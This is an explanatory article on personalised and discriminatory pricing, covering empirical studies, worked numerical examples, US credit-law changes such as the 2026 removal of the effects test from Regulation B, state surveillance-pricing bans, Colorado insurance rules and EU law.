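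Restricting the data did not reliably protect customers either. Dubé and Misra compared 62 combinations of the information that ZipRecruiter might use to set prices. The best combination for customers gave them 87 per cent of the total surplus they would have had under a single price. Prices based only on the benefits a firm offered its staff cost each customer almost $1 more than prices that also used the type of company and the number of jobs it wanted to advertise. A rule that removes variables could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect.

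Newer evidence from taxis in Prague shows a similar pattern. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises a 2025 paper by Nicholas Buchholz and four co-authors on Liftago, a platform where drivers bid for each ride and the passenger chooses among the bids. Buchholz's team used 1.9 million ride requests to estimate how much each passenger cared about price and waiting time, then simulated other ways of setting fares.

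If the platform set each trip's fare without regard to who the passenger was, its profit would nearly triple and consumer surplus would fall by about a third. If it then personalised the fares, consumer surplus would fall by another 2 to 3 per cent, but 62.5 per cent of passengers would gain. The passengers most sensitive to price and waiting would have nearly three times as much surplus, and the least sensitive would lose about half of theirs. The platform's profit would rise by about 8 per cent and the drivers' by 13 per cent.

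Microeconomic Insights concludes that the platform's power to set fares does more harm than its use of personal data. This conclusion comes from simulations that assume drivers would not leave after a large pay cut, which is plausible only because Liftago provides a small part of their income. Both studies also group buyers by how they respond to prices, not by race or sex. They suggest that returning to a single price would hurt most buyers, but members of a particular protected group might mostly be among the minority who would gain.

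Few companies will let researchers randomise their prices. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) instead uses ordinary records to work out how consumer surplus could have changed when a firm moved from one price to several. It assumes that the firm chose the prices that maximised its revenue. This assumption narrows the range of possible changes more than the usual one, that people buy less at higher prices, but the results would be misleading if prejudice or error kept the seller from maximising revenue.

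### When the price gap comes from prejudice

An equal-price rule reduces a seller's profit if the seller was charging groups different prices based on accurate estimates of their willingness to pay. A prejudiced seller loses profit by charging the minority more, and the rule can restore some of it. The monopolist with a discrimination coefficient of 10 charged the majority 60 and the minority 65. If the groups are the same size and it must charge one price, it treats the average cost of a sale as 25 and charges everyone 62.50.

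| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus per member of the majority | 8 | 7.03 |
| Surplus per member of the minority | 6.13 | 7.03 |
| Money profit from one member of each group | 31.75 | 31.88 |
| Seller's displeasure at serving the minority | 3.50 | 3.75 |

An unprejudiced seller would make a profit of 32, so this seller's prejudice was costing it 0.25, and the rule restores half of that. The seller is richer but feels worse off, because it now serves more people it dislikes. The majority also loses, because its price now includes part of the markup caused by the seller's prejudice.

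The rule raises social welfare from 45.88 to 45.94 if welfare is the sum of surplus and money profit, but lowers it from 42.38 to 42.19 if the seller's displeasure is also subtracted. Economists usually leave displeasure out, and there is a good moral reason to do so, since counting it would give a more hateful seller a stronger claim to keep its prices.

A seller with mistaken beliefs gains more from the rule. The monopolist that overestimated one group's values charged that group 60 when 50 was the best price for both groups. If it had to set one price, it would charge 54.44, and its profit from one member of each group would rise from 21.25 to 22.01. The group it had overcharged would pay 5.56 less, and the other group would pay 4.44 more because of the seller's mistake about the first.

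## What does the law now require of automated prices?

American federal law forbids a seller from charging men 60 and women 50 for a loan based on their sex. No general federal statute forbids the same practice for razors, although New York and some other states do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers homes and mortgages. For most other prices, state lawmakers have begun to restrict the use of personal data. Federal agencies, meanwhile, have stopped enforcing part of the older law on credit.

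### Charging by group

A rule against disparate treatment forbids a lender to price by a protected characteristic. Under the credit act, these characteristics include race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Becker's lender, who charges a group more out of dislike, breaks the rule, and so does Phelps's lender, who charges the group more because its members actually default more often. The rule also bars the American lending platform from adding sex to its model, even to stop overcharging women.

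Congress made an exception for age, so a lender may use a scoring system that considers it if the system is statistically sound and does not count age against elderly applicants. Lenders may make the kind of inference Phelps described from age, within these limits, but not from race or sex.

Outside credit and housing, a Reconstruction-era civil rights statute bars racial discrimination in contracts, including shop purchases. Claimants under this statute must prove intent, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for lawyers who represent consumers.

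Software makes the explicit use of group membership easy to prove, because an auditor can change that one field and run the same application again. But a rule that bans only explicit use of group membership does not cover proxies for it.

### Neutral criteria with unequal effects

Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the credit act, also applied to discrimination that lenders did not intend. It used the "effects test" from employment cases such as *Griggs*. A practice could break the law if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a way that had less unequal effects.

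Suppose the insurer in the neighbourhood example were a lender with the same costs, 100 + 50x + 40g, and had deleted g from its model.

1. A claimant shows that group 1 pays 167.2 on average and group 0 pays 122.8.
2. The lender answers that neighbourhood predicts its costs, which is a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant replies that averaging g out would also price by neighbourhood, and would narrow the gap from 44.4 to 30.

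The lender could object that averaging out raises its typical error from 16 to 20, and a court would have to decide whether the less accurate prices meet the business need equally well. Nobody would have to prove the lender's intent. The remaining gap of 30 would probably survive, because the neighbourhood itself affects costs. If past exclusion put group 1 in that neighbourhood, the effects test would remove the proxy, but the price would still reflect the rest of the harm from that exclusion.

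The test can also catch prejudice that nobody can prove. If loan officers are allowed to reduce rates at their discretion and women get fewer reductions, a claimant does not have to show that any officer disliked women.

#### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate-impact liability as far as they could. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, which it writes. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the change as proposed. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

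Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neutral criteria break the law only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to help or harm people by group.

Other agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. The FTC enforces the credit act against nonbank lenders, including many car dealers.

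In the neighbourhood example, deleting g raised the weight on neighbourhood from 50 to 74. The word "intention" in the new wording makes the extra 24 lawful, because nobody chose that result. A lender that tested its model, found the proxy and kept it for accuracy would probably be safe too. Under the Supreme Court's usual test, from a 1979 case on hiring preferences for veterans, intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

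#### The argument about the statute

The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the credit act does not support disparate-impact claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, relying heavily on a phrase about results, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied entirely on congressional committee reports, which are not law.

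Opponents reply that in the same case the Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing act's section on mortgages, which has no phrase about results either. The CFPB answers that the mortgage section exempts appraisers who consider neutral factors, an exemption that would be pointless if considering such factors could never break the law. It argues that the credit act's exemptions cover only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as the use of age.

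Both sides also cite the act's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Opponents infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB thinks the wording may only distinguish degrees of intent. The provision does little to settle the dispute, because the act also requires lenders to notify applicants they reject, and a lender can forget to do so.

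The act's history supports the opponents. A Senate report from 1976 said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*. Federal regulators then read the act that way for almost fifty years. One appeals court held in 1982 that the act allows disparate-impact claims, but two later ones assumed this without deciding it. The question is close, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

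#### The argument about consequences

The CFPB also fears that the effects test pushes lenders to watch the racial balance of their loans and correct it by treating individuals differently, which could violate the Constitution. It adds that the test may burden developers of AI models that could extend credit to more people.

Opponents replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender balancing its loans by race. They also pointed out that a loan to one applicant does not take a loan from another, whereas a university has a fixed number of places. Their strongest practical point is that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision.

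The constitutional objection is weak against averaging out group membership, because the lender still charges any two applicants with the same record the same price. It is stronger against methods that adjust each applicant's data by group.

#### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with the act, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, that the bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

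*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second challenge. Both suits also challenge parts of the rule that have little to do with prices. These parts narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and stop for-profit lenders from running special credit programmes for people of a particular race or sex.

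#### What survives

Borrowers can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit act, but they must now persuade a court that the CFPB has misread it. Mortgage borrowers are in a stronger position because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling interprets the housing act itself, so it would survive the repeal of the housing department's regulation. The housing act also covers home equity and home improvement loans.

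For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, much now depends on the borrower's state. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes cover unintended effects. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may cover them. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

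Lenders are also contesting the state rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes an industry suit arguing, much as the CFPB does, that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

The law firm Cooley warns lenders in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the housing act and state law may still impose liability for unequal effects. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would therefore hardly change their compliance programmes. That may be true of a national mortgage bank, but an online lender that makes only personal loans faces less risk of liability. The women whom the lending platform overcharged borrowed from such a lender.

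### Limits on personal data

Credit and housing laws do not cover the prices of groceries or taxi rides. For such purchases, lawmakers have tried to restrict the data that sellers use to guess what each customer would pay. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, tracked more than 100 such bills in 2026 (*Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, 2026), and three states had passed broad laws by early August.

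These laws do not require anyone to prove that a protected group pays more. When New York City's council debated its own ban, it cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said the app charged people more when their phone batteries were low because they might have no other way home. If that is true, the company was guessing at each passenger's outside option, and a ban on using personal data would stop it whether or not those passengers belonged to a protected group. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, adds that there is little public evidence of how common such pricing is.

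| | Whom it covers | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services | Using personal data to charge a customer more for food exempt from sales tax | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct the breach | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers of goods and food delivery services | Customised prices based on personal data that technology has collected | Attorney general | 1 February 2027 |
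| New Jersey | Anyone who sells groceries, including cleaning products and toiletries | Algorithmic prices that vary between people because of personal data | Attorney general and customers | 1 August 2027 |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product | The city's consumer department, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council passed it on 12 November 2026 |

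Of the three state laws, FPF describes a clause on protected groups only in Maryland's. A covered shop or delivery service may not use protected-class data to sell a product if this has the effect of denying the customer an advantage that others receive. Protected-class data includes information that identifies a protected characteristic "directly or by implication", so a postcode or language setting might count if it reveals a customer's ethnicity. The clause also refers to effects, which the CFPB says the credit act does not do. But it covers few sellers, and customers cannot sue under it.

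Connecticut also requires disclosure, including from businesses outside retail. A business that uses personal data to set a price, other than to give a discount, and advertises that price must state that it used the customer's data to increase it. The duty does not apply if the price is the genuine market price, which could be a broad exception.

New Jersey lets customers sue for three times their loss, but FPF points out that nobody yet knows how courts would calculate that loss. In the base example, a group A customer who paid 60 lost 10 compared with group B's price, but 5.56 compared with the 54.44 the seller would charge if it had to set one price. A group B customer who paid 50 lost nothing, although the seller used their data too.

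Seattle's ban became law in October 2026. New York City's council approved its bill by 44 votes to 5 after its speaker, Julie Menin, answered objections from companies such as Uber (Tissera, 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*).

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data, but it does not restrict the price itself. The notice could still narrow price gaps between customers if they resent the practice enough to buy less.

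In June 2026 New York's legislature also passed a ban, the One Fair Price Act. Campbell (2026), in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*, reported that lawmakers did not restrict electronic shelf labels, whereas New Jersey will halt new ones for a year from February 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 November, and Smalley reports that its supporters fear she will weaken it if she signs it.

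California's bill, AB 2564, had passed one chamber by August. Smalley's November list of states with bans contains neither California nor Colorado.

Older consumer law can also apply to some of the same conduct. Several California district attorneys accused the retailer Target of showing customers in its car parks lower prices than it showed customers inside its shops. A shopper who is already inside is less likely to go elsewhere, so this too resembles pricing by outside option. Target paid $5 million to settle the case in 2022.

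### What the exceptions allow

All three state laws allow some discounts and some price differences that reflect costs, and New York City's bill exempts genuine discounts and rewards. A shop in the base example could set a list price of 60 and send coupons worth 10 to group B. Both groups would then pay what they paid before.

Maryland's law comes closest to allowing this, because it forbids only higher prices and exempts promotions and temporary discounts. But a seller who sets the list price can get the same result by giving some customers a discount as by charging others more. A shop that used sex to decide who got the coupons would still breach the clause on protected-class data, while one that used browsing history would breach it only if that history identified a protected group.

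Connecticut and New Jersey require more openness. Connecticut allows discounts to attract new customers or win back old ones, but the seller must post the discounted price and its terms. In New Jersey, a discount's conditions must be public, and the discount must be open to everyone in a broadly defined group or to all members of a loyalty scheme.

Publicity changes prices only if the people who would otherwise pay more can claim the discount. If everyone in group A could also buy at 50, the seller would earn 26.25 from one member of each group. It would earn 26.69 by withdrawing the discount and charging everybody 54.44. If the discount is for students and nobody in group A is a student, the prices stay at 60 and 50.

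A ban without these exceptions would remove low prices along with high ones, and the trials of personalised pricing suggest that many small buyers would be worse off. Public discounts are a reasonable compromise, because customers can at least see the discounts they don't get. They are least helpful to customers who would buy anyway because they have no alternative.

The exceptions for costs are easier to defend, since they resemble Strack and Yang's rule of equal prices at equal cost. Maryland's goes further and lets a shop charge different prices where supply or demand differs between places. In the earlier example, residents of a district with three food shops instead of nine could lawfully pay 40 instead of 28, even if past segregation caused both the shortage of shops and the make-up of the population. Because such a price needs no data about any individual, the data laws do little about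 crowding.

These laws do not cover most prejudice either. A shopkeeper who dislikes a customer's appearance and quotes a higher price uses no algorithm, so New Jersey's law does not apply, though ordinary civil rights law may.

### Insurers in Colorado

The new data laws mostly don't apply to insurers. The bans in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey cover food or retail goods, and New York's disclosure law exempts insurers. An insurer could hardly estimate a customer's risk without data about that customer, so a general ban on using personal data to set prices would work badly for insurance.

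Colorado instead regulates the results of using the data. A 2021 law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, such as credit records or shopping habits, or models that use it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. Using the data is unfair if the data correlates with a protected characteristic and its use produces a disproportionately bad outcome for the group, beyond what the data's relationship to losses and costs can reasonably justify.

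The neighbourhood example shows why that last condition matters. An insurer that deletes g and charges 182 where x = 1 can say that its customers there cost that much on average. The regulator can say that part of the price is a proxy for group membership. Both are true, and the statute's wording does not make clear which should prevail.

Since 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator has required life insurers to keep records of their external data and models, oversee them at senior level and check them for unfair discrimination. In 2025 it extended these duties to car and health insurers.

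In September 2023 it also published a draft rule on statistical testing for life insurers. The law does not require insurers to ask customers their race, so the draft told them to estimate it from names and addresses. An insurer would then compare approval rates and premiums per $1,000 of cover between groups. If it found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 per cent in premiums, or 5 percentage points in approvals, it would have to look for the data responsible. This is an outcome test of the kind Gillis recommends, followed by a search for proxies.

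A fixed threshold leaves price gaps below it unexamined. If an insurer charged one group 104 and another 100 for the same cover and risk, the 4 per cent gap would not trigger a search, even if it came from a proxy that the insurer could easily remove.

### The European Union

EU law on indirect discrimination covers ordinary shops as well as lenders. A 2000 directive forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin in goods and services offered to the public, and a 2004 directive forbids discrimination by sex. Both cover neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A retailer whose software charged women more through a proxy for sex would have to justify the practice, whatever the retailer had intended. No equivalent directive covers religion, age or disability for goods and services in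 general. The *Test-Achats* ruling removed the exception that had let insurers price by sex.

Since May 2022, online sellers in the EU have also had to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. They do not have to reveal which data they used or what other people paid, so customers cannot tell from the notice whether personalisation raised or lowered their price.

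The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. It also limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. It is less clear whether a shop's price can count. Guidance from European data protection authorities suggests that it might if it is high enough to effectively bar someone from buying. In the base example, the group A customer who values the good at 55 refuses to pay 60. The GDPR's limit would protect this customer only if a court accepted that being priced out by 5 is a significant effect.

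The limits on sensitive data also make it harder for a seller to check its prices for bias. The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Its list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing. The duties for these systems, which have not yet taken effect, cover areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, but do not specify which measure of price must be equal between groups.
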